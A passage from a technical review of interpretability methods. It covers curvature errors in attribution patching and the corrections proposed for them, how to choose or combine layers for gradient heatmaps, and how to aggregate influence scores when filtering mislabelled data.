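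The experiment is strong evidence that normalisation is not the main cause of the residual-stream errors, at least in this model and on this task. Patch size could still explain them, because a large patch also moves attention weights and MLP neurons far from their starting values. However, fine-tuning may have made the remaining layers more non-linear as they adapted to the loss of normalisation, and the control model could not reveal that.

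### The error as curvature

Following the score along the patch shows why size matters with or without normalisation. Let $f(t) = M(a + t\delta)$, so that $t = 0$ is the original run and $t = 1$ is the patched one. The gradient estimate is the slope at the start, $f'(0)$, and the exact effect is $f(1) - f(0)$. Expanding to second order gives

$$\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi$$

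Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation. (The $H$ in influence functions held second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights.) The last two terms together are the Taylor error. The quadratic term measures how much the score curves along the patch at its starting point, and the remainder $\Phi$ accounts for changes in that curvature farther along the patch. If the patch doubles in size, the estimate doubles but the quadratic term quadruples, so the relative error roughly doubles as long as $\Phi$ is small.

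Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn this into a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite the score's name, a low value is good. When the score is near 0, the path is almost straight at its start. When it is near 1, the quadratic term is about as large as the estimate, so including it can roughly double the estimate or cancel it. The score does not include $\Phi$, which grows with the cube of the patch size. If the second derivatives change along the patch at a rate of at most $L$, $\Phi$ is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$.

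Taking the gradient at a different place can change the error even if the exact effect stays the same. Suppose $a = z^2$ and the score is $M = a$. Patching $z$ from 1 to 2 takes $a$ from 1 to 4, so the exact effect is 3 at either place. At $a$, the gradient is 1 and the change is 3, so the estimate is 3, which is exact. At $z$, the gradient is 2 and the change is 1, so the estimate is 2, which is too low by 1. The second derivative at $z$ is also 2, so the quadratic term is 1, and adding it gives the exact effect. The reliability score is 0 at $a$ and 0.5 at $z$.

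Using a later layer doesn't always improve the estimate, even though taking the gradient at $a$ removes the squaring step from the downstream network. Suppose the score is instead $M = \sqrt a$, which equals $z$. The exact effect and the estimate at $z$ are then both 1. At $a$, the gradient is ½ and the change is 3, so the estimate is 1.5. The estimate at $z$ is exact because the gradient passes through both the square and the square root, which cancel. The gradient at $a$ passes through only the square root, whose curvature causes the error.

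An MLP neuron's input and output are a practical example of $z$ and $a$. The neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input and passes on only the result, so an exact intervention has the same effect whether it patches the input or the output. Kramár and colleagues patch the output because the rest of the network responds more linearly to it than to the input.

An estimate can be too high or too low, depending on which way the curve bends. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between pairs of components. They compared the estimates with exact effects in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, which had to complete Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they conclude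 that the estimates are roughly twice the true effects. Random scatter also flattens a fitted line, so the factor of two is uncertain.

They then gradually moved the edges with the largest errors from their clean to their corrupted values. The score changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so its initial slope overestimated the final effect.

Gradient scores gave useful rankings even though their sizes were inaccurate. Syed and colleagues used them to try to recover circuits (the sets of components and connections that perform a task) that earlier researchers had mapped by hand. On two of three tasks, gradient scores recovered the circuits better than an established method that uses exact patches.

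### Curvature from later layers

The curvature could come from the component itself or from anything after it. For a neuron with input $z$, activation function $f$ and output $a$, the chain rule separates the two sources:

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{da} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{da^2}$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own function and the second from the network after it. Zhang and Wang argue that the second term matters far more. In three model families, the total curvature was between 2 and 66 times the local value $f''(z)$, and the correlation between them was 0.04. When they used the local value to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

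For neurons, this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, omits the factor $dM/da$ by which the chain rule multiplies $f''(z)$. This omission may partly explain why the correction fails. Another of their results suggests that the neuron's own function does matter. Correcting for total curvature reduced the error by 56–67% for patches to neuron inputs, but by only 2–7% for patches to outputs, which do not pass through that function.

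The argument is stronger for attention heads. A head adds its output directly to the residual stream, so any curvature in the effect of patching that output must come from later computation.

Zhang and Wang studied the heads with the largest effects on IOI (the top quarter) in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. High reliability scores were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, which contain the circuit for the task, and the errors were largest there. If each later layer added a similar amount of curvature, the estimates would be least reliable for heads near the input, which have longer downstream networks. A likely reason for the larger errors in the middle layers is that heads there carry information about the names that affects where later heads attend, so patching them causes large changes in attention weights.

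Zhang and Wang also measured how quickly the second derivatives change along a patch, which limits the remainder $\Phi$. In GPT-2, the median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as expected if a shorter downstream network is smoother. In Gemma-2-2B, the median stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout, with occasional spikes in early layers. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma's attention and MLP design spreads the non-linearity more evenly, but the two models differ in many other ways.

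### Adding the quadratic term

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the quadratic term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

They can compute this term without building the whole matrix $H$. The product of the gradient and the patch, $\nabla M\cdot\delta$, is a single number. Differentiating it with respect to the activation gives $H\delta$, and multiplying that by $\delta$ gives the term.

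For large patches, they split the path into $K$ equal steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each one. In theory, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the factual task, a model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
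|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

A single correction step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task tested, by 4% to 92%. It also helped with individual heads. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI, but its gradient estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 was a clear sign that the estimate was unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

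Pythia-410M on IOI is the exception. The correction more than doubled the error there because the patches were so large that the curvature at the start poorly predicted the rest of the path. The correction also increases the error in the square-root example. At $a = 1$, the quadratic term of −1.125 lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 0.375, further from the true effect of 1. Splitting the path into two steps gives 0.87. In Pythia, five steps reduced the error to 18.0%, slightly below its uncorrected level.

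The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrated gradients with ten steps along the same path left an error of 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 63.9% in Pythia-410M, almost the same as the five-step correction left. With enough steps, both methods should converge on the exact effect, which completeness guarantees for integrated gradients, so it is odd that two different approximations leave such similar, large errors. Either the paths have bends too sharp for both methods, or the estimated and exact interventions differ in something besides curvature.

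The correction's compute requirements also limit its practical use. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for a single step and ten for five steps. An exact patch has no approximation error and needs one forward pass, which Nanda estimates takes about half the compute of a backward pass. By this count, patching is the better choice for a researcher with a short list of doubtful heads. The correction is more useful as evidence of where the errors come from.

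The reliability score has a similar drawback as a screening tool, because it contains the quadratic term, so anyone who has computed it could add the one-step correction with no extra compute. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads in GPT-2 kept 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute, a figure that seems to exclude the computation of the scores.

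### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can miss an important component when these effects have opposite signs. (This is unrelated to the cancellation among training examples discussed earlier.)

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. The direct path is linear, so the gradient estimates its effect correctly. The indirect path has some curvature, and the gradient estimates its effect as −10. The estimated total is then zero, so an 11% error on one path removes the component from the ranking.

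Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, which removes every indirect effect that passes through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new score on one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

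The sum has $L$ terms but the divisor is $L - 1$, because blocking the component's own layer also blocks its direct effect.

Suppose a component sits in layer 1 of a three-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 2. Blocking layer 1 gives an estimate of 0. Blocking layer 2 leaves only the direct effect, 10. Blocking layer 3 leaves the original estimate of 0 unchanged. The new score is 10/2 = 5, five times the true effect. But it puts the component back on the list for exact patching, which gives the correct value.

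Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B, using one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. They highlight three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching ranked far too low and GradDrop ranked much better. Two of these had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its effects along different indirect paths may have cancelled each other instead. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another.

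The improved method, AtP\*, changes where it takes the gradient for queries and keys. When a head attends almost entirely to one token, a small change to a query or key barely moves the attention weight, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change can still matter. Suppose the attention weight is a sigmoid function of a matching score, and a patch lowers that score from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015.

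AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then applies the gradient to the change in those weights. As in the example with $a = z^2$, the intervention stays the same, but the gradient is taken after the most strongly curved step. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On the city prompts, this recomputation accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

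Indirect effects from early components can pass through more later layers, so there are more opportunities for cancellation. But Kramár and colleagues ranked components from all layers together, so their ranking doesn't show how often cancellation affects each layer.

Exact patching can hide a component's normal role too, because it measures the total effect after later layers have adjusted. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when the head that usually supplies the answer fails. Nanda points out that this adjustment may nearly cancel the effect of a full patch, even though the gradient at the start of the patch is large. A redundant head then gets a high gradient attribution despite its small exact effect, an error that may be useful to someone looking for redundancy.

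### Learning the error from a few exact patches

A researcher can also measure some of the errors and use them to correct other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, from October 2026, introduces a method called Guided-AP that does this. For a single prompt, it works within one layer at a time:

1. Estimate the effect of every component in the layer from the gradient.
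2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and measure a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches for the components with the largest estimates.

The method works because errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. If most estimates in a layer are about 0.02 too low, raising them all by 0.02 helps even though their errors differ somewhat. Using the median keeps a few very large errors from distorting the shift.

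In Gemma-2-9B, 256 exact measurements covered less than 2% of a layer's 14,336 neurons. Average error was 17–26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely into exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14–18% lower.

The sample has to represent the whole layer. In a control experiment, the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, which they had already measured, and applied it to the rest. This increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for Gemma on IOI.

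The same idea works across prompts when a component has similar errors each time. For attention heads in two Qwen models, the researchers averaged each head's errors over one set of prompts and used that average to correct the head's estimated average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75–79% without any exact patches on the new prompts. Using the first set's exact effects instead of gradient estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error, evidently because the effects carried over between prompts less well than the errors did.

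On IOI, however, the correction raised Qwen2.5's error by 52%, possibly because of biased sampling. To save computation, the researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

The single-prompt version does not require a theory of how error varies with depth. Samples of 32 or 64 components gave most of the benefit in Gemma, and researchers can also use such a sample to estimate the typical size of errors in a layer. They could then report a margin of error for each layer when comparing attribution scores between layers.

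## Rules for selecting layers or combining them

Researchers can use exact patching to check a component's score at any layer. The comparable tests need labelled object positions for heatmaps and many retraining runs for influence scores, so most people can't run them for every layer. Researchers have instead looked for a measurement that takes little compute and predicts which layer will work, or combined several layers to avoid choosing one.

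### Class information as a guide

Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much each layer's features reveal about the class, partly to explain Grad-CAM's failures and partly to get weights for combining layers. Their first measure, feature spread, is the average distance between one image's features and the average image's:

$$\gamma_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lvert \bar a_i - \bar a\rvert$$

Here $\bar a_i$ lists the channel activations of layer $j$ for image $i$, each averaged over the grid, and $\bar a$ is the average of these lists over $M$ images drawn evenly from the classes. If a layer gives nearly the same list for every image, its spread is close to zero and it can't separate the classes.

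Feature spread depends on the scale of a layer's activations, which is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights that multiply them doubles the spread but leaves the output unchanged. The second measure, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations, avoids this problem because the classifier's weights can adjust to any scale.

Both measures take little work, because they need only class labels and one computation per network. But they describe a layer's features and don't account for the heatmap method applied there. In both networks tested, classifier accuracy rose up to the last layer, so choosing the most accurate layer would always mean choosing the last one. That layer gave the best pointing-game score in 20 of 36 comparisons (nine methods on two networks, with all images and with difficult ones). It was the wrong choice,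 for example, for the plain gradient on ResNet50, which gives a uniform map at that layer however good the features are.

### The noise detection rate

For influence scores, the cancellation ratio was a poor predictor of how well a layer worked. Vitel and Chhabra proposed the noise detection rate as a replacement:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{\text{mislabelled examples among the lowest-scoring 30\%}}{\text{all mislabelled examples}}$$

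Of the 4,500 training examples, 900 have flipped labels, and the filter removes 1,350 examples. Random removal would catch about 270 (30%) of the flipped examples. A perfect filter would catch all 900 and also delete 450 clean examples.

The table gives the rank correlation between this rate and accuracy after retraining. Each row is a different way of aggregating scores, explained later, and each range covers five influence methods.

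| Aggregation | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Rank | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Vote | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The rate predicts accuracy much better than the cancellation ratio does, but it's far from reliable. One likely reason is that the rate doesn't reflect which clean examples the filter deletes. Two filters with a rate of 60% would each remove 540 mislabelled examples and 810 clean ones. If one filter removes nearly all of its 810 from a single class, the retrained model will probably be worse. Vitel and Chhabra also measured the rate at every cut-off and took the area under the resulting curve. With averaged scores, that area correlated with accuracy at only 0.3 to 0.6.

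The larger difficulty is that computing the rate requires knowing which labels are wrong, and anyone who knew that could delete them. A possible workaround is to flip some labels at random in a copy of the data, find the layer that works best for detecting them, and use that layer on the original. This would avoid retraining the model for each candidate layer. But it assumes that real mistakes resemble random flips, and human annotators probably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous examples. It also selects a layer only for finding label errors, and different layers worked best for matching instructions by category.

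Computing influence on the second of the two small matrices that LoRA adds for the attention values caught the most flipped labels in all four models and did best in most of the instruction-matching tests. Vitel and Chhabra therefore recommend computing influence there. Their advice applies only to models fine-tuned with LoRA, and it doesn't specify a depth, since the detection rate peaked in late layers of RoBERTa-Large and in early to middle layers of the deeper models.

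### Weighted combinations of heatmaps

A late heatmap usually finds the right object but is coarse, while an early one is detailed but often marks the wrong things. Rebuffi and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by enlarging the maps $m_j$ from all layers to the same size and combining them with weights $\gamma_j$ that add up to 1. They did this by addition and by multiplication:

$$M_{\text{sum}} = \sum_j \gamma_j\, m_j, \qquad M_{\text{product}} = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

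Multiplying maps lowers a region's score more than adding them does when its scores differ between layers. Suppose two maps have equal weights. A background edge scores 0.1 on the late map and 0.9 on the early one, while a smooth patch of the cat's fur scores 0.9 and 0.4. Addition gives 0.5 for the edge and 0.65 for the fur, so the edge remains fairly bright. Multiplying the square roots of the scores gives 0.3 and 0.6. For the two methods with full published results, the product beat the sum in 25 of 32 comparisons.

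They tried four sets of weights: classifier accuracy, feature spread, depth (the layer's number divided by the number of layers), and equal weights. The next table compares each method's best combination with its best single layer on the pointing game, in percentage points.

| Method | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | +1.0 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +2.9 |
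| Selective NormGrad | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.2 | +0.3 | −6.0 | −6.2 |
| Plain gradient | −0.6 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| NormGrad | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | −1.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Combining layers raised the score of gradient times activation on ResNet50 from 90.2% to 91.2%, the best result for any method on that network, but lowered Grad-CAM's score on VGG16 from 86.6% to 80.6%. Rebuffi and colleagues write that combining layers consistently improves several methods, but only the first two methods in the table improved in all four columns. Across the nine methods, combining layers improved results in 13 comparisons, made no difference in one and worsened them in 22.

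The two methods that gained both keep the differences in the gradient between positions and account for whether a feature raises or lowers the class score, so their early maps contain some information about where the object is. Grad-CAM's early maps on VGG16 contain little of this information, and giving them weight makes a good late map worse.

The choice of weights mattered too. These are the gains for gradient times activation with the product:

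| Weights | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | +0.87 | +1.84 | +0.42 | +2.91 |
| Feature spread | +1.01 | +1.78 | −2.92 | −6.80 |
| Depth | +0.52 | +0.72 | +0.49 | +2.87 |
| Equal | +0.32 | +0.83 | −0.25 | +0.52 |

Weighting maps by feature spread worked as well as weighting them by classifier accuracy on ResNet50 but very badly on VGG16, so tests on ResNet50 alone would not have revealed the problem. In VGG16, the spread falls over the last two layers because their activations are smaller in scale, so this rule gives too little weight to the best maps.

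Weighting layers by classifier accuracy was safe on both networks, but weighting by depth did about equally well on VGG16 and requires no measurement. Much of the benefit of using classifier accuracy may therefore come from giving later layers more weight. In the table of best combinations, the winner was also chosen from eight candidates by test score, which can inflate its result, although the best single layer had the same advantage. Outside the pointing game, Rebuffi and colleagues show a few maps for an image-captioning model, where a combination of three layers looks sharper than any one of them, but they give no scores.

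### Adding detail to a late map

LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradient over positions, can combine maps from several layers. Englebert and colleagues found that the combined maps have higher resolution but contain noise from the gradients. LayerCAM's recommended settings rescale the maps from the first two layers, so it still treats early and late layers differently.

Their own method, Poly-CAM, uses no gradients. It starts from the map at the last layer and adds detail one layer at a time, moving towards the input. The weight of each channel comes from the masking experiments described earlier. If $S_l$ is the weighted sum of the channels at layer $l$, with negative values set to zero, then the map $P_l$ is

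$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(S_l)\odot \mathrm{enlarge}(P_{l+1})$$

LNorm divides each value by the average of its block, where a block is the set of fine cells that lie under one coarse cell. Suppose a coarse cell on the cat has a value of 0.8 and covers four fine cells with values 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so LNorm leaves them unchanged, and the new map has 3.2, 0, 0 and 0. A coarse cell on the background has a value of 0.1 and covers fine cells with values 8, 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by their average of 4 gives 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the new map has 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. (This ignores some smoothing when the coarse map is enlarged.)

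Each block keeps the average it had in the coarse map, and the early layer changes only how values are spread within the block. The background therefore stays faint, even though the early activations were twice as strong there. In a weighted sum, a strong early map can make the background bright by itself. Englebert and colleagues report that LNorm was critical to their results.

Like the depth weights, the rule is based on the observation that late layers separate classes better. But it makes a stronger assumption, because an early layer can never restore a region that the late map missed. If the last layer's map is wrong, Poly-CAM produces a sharper map with the same error.

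Englebert and colleagues report that Poly-CAM was competitive with earlier methods on insertion and deletion, and that it located class-specific features more precisely. Poly-CAM takes a lot of compute. The five layers it uses in VGG16 have 1,472 channels in total, so the version that both shows and hides each channel's region needs nearly 3,000 runs of the model per photo.

### Winsor-CAM and its adjustable setting

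Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, returned to gradients and combined Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. Their weights are different for each photo and class:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map at each layer and enlarge it to the size of the largest.
2. Average the layer's channel weights to get one importance score. If the average is zero or negative, drop the layer.
3. Find the value at percentile $p$ of the remaining scores, and lower any higher score to that value.
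4. Rescale the scores to lie between 0.1 and 1, and use them as weights in a sum of the maps.

The third step, Winsorization, stops a few layers with very large scores from dominating the map. If the user sets $p$ to 100, nothing changes, while at 0 all the remaining layers get equal weight. Wall and colleagues present $p$ as a way for an expert to move between fine textures and whole objects.

They fine-tuned six networks on 933 single-class photos from PASCAL VOC and tested the maps on 928 others. Their main measure was overlap, the area shared by the highlighted region and the true object, divided by the total area the two cover. They also used insertion and deletion. The table shows their results for DenseNet121 on correctly classified photos.

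| Heatmap | Overlap (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, same $p$ for every photo | 0.441 to 0.445 | 0.636 to 0.643 | 0.208 to 0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best $p$ for each photo | 0.468 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

The last row is the main result, but nobody could obtain it in practice. For each photo and each measure, Wall and colleagues computed the score at 11 values of $p$ and kept the best. Finding the best overlap score requires the true outline of the object. They describe this as simulating an expert who adjusts the setting by hand, but a real expert wouldn't have the outline, and wouldn't need the heatmap if they did.

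The third row is the fair comparison. Winsor-CAM with a fixed setting overlaps the object better than the last layer alone does, by about 0.05, but most of that gain comes from plain averaging. The clipping seems to do very little, since overlap was 0.442 with all remaining layers weighted equally and 0.443 with no clipping. These two variants differ from plain averaging mainly because Winsor-CAM drops the layers with negative scores. That rule is questionable, because a layer whose channel weights are 5, −3 and −3 has a negative average and is dropped even though one of its channels strongly supports the class. On insertion and deletion, every fixed setting was slightly worse than the plain average.

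Wall and colleagues chose DenseNet121 for the fixed-setting test because Winsor-CAM had done best on it. It is also the only one of the six networks on which plain averaging beat the last layer for overlap. On ResNet50, averaging scored 0.334 and the last layer 0.354. The structure of a DenseNet may explain the exception. As in DenseNet-201, the last convolution supplies only a few of the classifier's channels (here 32 of 1,024), so the last-layer map omits most of the evidence. Averaging the maps within the final block alone raised overlap from 0.390 to 0.425. The gain may therefore come less from early textures than from late channels that the last-layer map omits.

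On EfficientNet-B0, the last layer had better overlap than Winsor-CAM, even when Winsor-CAM used the best $p$ for each photo. Although Winsor-CAM is meant to use every layer, Wall and colleagues left out some of this network's convolutions by hand, because layers that only mix channels would have distorted the weights.

The Winsor-CAM paper also reports results on a second kind of image, colonoscopy pictures with polyps. With the best $p$ for each image, Winsor-CAM again scored higher than the last layer on DenseNet121 (0.367 against 0.313) but clearly lower on EfficientNet-B0 (0.241 against 0.342). The paper doesn't report results with a fixed $p$ for these pictures.

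### Averages, ranks and votes

Someone using influence scores to clean a dataset has a score for every pair of training and validation examples at every layer, and must combine these across layers and validation examples to get one score per training example. The usual method is to average or, equivalently, add them. Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives, both of which ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

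Rank aggregation ranks the training examples by score for each validation example, then adds up each training example's ranks. For each validation example, vote aggregation gives $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next lowest, and so on down to one. The filter then removes the training examples with the lowest rank totals or the most votes.

The next table uses five invented training examples and three validation examples. Ranks start at 0 for the lowest score. The filter removes two examples, so $k$ is 2.

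| Training example | Score with 1st | Score with 2nd | Score with 3rd | Average | Rank total | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | 9 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −20 | −5.3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 9 | 0 |

Each scheme would remove a different example first. Averaging picks B because of one extreme score. Ranking picks C, which is consistently near the bottom. Voting picks A because it ranks last for two of the validation examples, and its very high score for the third doesn't count in its favour.

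The right choice depends on the purpose. An average of TracIn scores can be derived as an estimate of a training example's effect on the average validation loss. If B really does raise the loss on the third validation example that much, it should be removed first. Ranks and votes don't estimate such an effect, so the case for them depends on how well the filters work.

For TracIn on Mistral, they worked very differently. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight datasets gives the following, in per cent:

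| Layers used | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| First quarter | 75.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Second quarter | 73.3 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Third quarter | 70.8 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Last quarter | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| Output head | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |

Random removal gave 73.6%. With averaging, the output head looks useless and the first quarter looks best, 5 points ahead. With voting, every layer choice beats random removal, and the results all fall within one point of each other. Switching from averaging to voting moved the output head from rank 12 to rank 1, tied with ten other combinations that all use voting. On RoBERTa-Large, it moved from rank 10 to rank 2.

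A layer's apparent quality therefore depends partly on the aggregation method. If an experiment finds one layer better than another with averaged scores, the ranking may change with another method. The results of using all layers also depend on aggregation. Averaged over all layers, TracIn did no better than with the output head alone, probably because the head's large gradients dominate the total. With voting, all layers together came within 0.3 points of the best group.

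Ranking removes differences in scale and drops the misclassified validation examples, yet it hardly helped the output head. Voting differs by ignoring high positions, so its benefit must come from that. The factored form of last-layer influence suggests why. Suppose a mislabelled training example has an error of 0.9 and a clean one 0.1. Validation examples have errors of 0.1 or −0.1, depending on their label, and the feature similarity is always 100. The mislabelled example then scores 9 with half of the validation set and −9 with the other half, while the clean one scores 1 and −1. Both examples average zero and have middling rank totals. But the mislabelled example comes last for half of the validation set, so it collects far more votes.

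Vitel and Chhabra did find that TracIn often gave mislabelled examples extreme scores in both directions. The explanation also fits the results for cosine influence, which discards the size of the gradient and so should not gain from voting. On Mistral, voting mostly made cosine influence worse. For example, its accuracy on SST-2 with the second quarter of the layers fell from 88.9% to 76.4%.

If this is what happens, voting on the output head mainly finds training examples with large errors. That is a sensible way to look for wrong labels, but the training loss would identify the same examples without any influence score. The output head's recovery of wrong labels would then be weak evidence that last-layer gradients estimate influence well.

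Voting doesn't always help. On Llama it raised TracIn's accuracy with the output head from 68.9% to 71.7%, still well below the 76.3% from random removal, and it tended to make results worse on CoLA and QQP. The number of votes also has to be chosen. When Vitel and Chhabra varied $k$ on Qwen, on a scale where 30 matches their 30% filter, TracIn and DataInf caught the most flipped labels between 10 and 50, while cosine influence did worst near 50 and improved above it. They leave open how $k$ should change with the amount of noise, and finding the best value again requires known bad labels. They tested the voting filters only on GLUE datasets with randomly flipped labels, so it's unclear whether voting would help trace the causes of a single prediction.

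### Choosing the most plausible result

Researchers without a trusted rule may be tempted to try several layers and keep the one whose output makes the most sense. Englebert and colleagues come close to endorsing this. They warn that the insertion and deletion metrics create unnatural images, and call visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing heatmaps.

Looking at the maps can expose obvious failures, such as a map that is blank or highlights the whole image. Choosing a layer this way is risky, because it assumes the answer the heatmap is supposed to provide. Wall and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises wolves by the forest behind them. An accurate map would highlight the trees. Someone comparing layers by eye would probably reject that map, choose one that happened to outline the animal, and then trust a model that can't recognise a wolf outside a forest.

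The danger of choosing a map because it looks right grows with the number of options. With Winsor-CAM, the map's overlap with the object was at most 0.445 at any fixed setting, but picking the best of 11 settings for each photo raised it to 0.468, even though the model and the evidence it used had not changed. A person choosing by eye makes the same kind of selection, but compares the maps with their own expectations instead of the object's true outline.

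A more plausible map can also do worse on a test of the model's behaviour. On the colonoscopy pictures, ResNet50's last-layer map barely overlapped the polyps, scoring 0.081, while Winsor-CAM scored 0.293 with the best setting for each image. Winsor-CAM did better on insertion too, at 0.928 against 0.734. But removing the pixels that the last-layer map ranked highest lowered the model's confidence far more, with a deletion score of 0.360 against 0.664 for Winsor-CAM. The insertion and deletion tests rank the two maps in opposite orders, so the better overlap isn't enough to tell which map describes the model more accurately.

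It is easy to make the same mistake with lists of influential training examples. Examples that share words with the test sentence look convincing, and scores from the embedding layer are higher for those examples. A reader who picks the layer with the most sensible list may therefore be picking the one that best finds similar text, which is not necessarily the one that best estimates which examples changed the model. Choosing the layer on separate data before looking at the cases of interest at least prevents people from picking the layer that gives the answer they hoped for.
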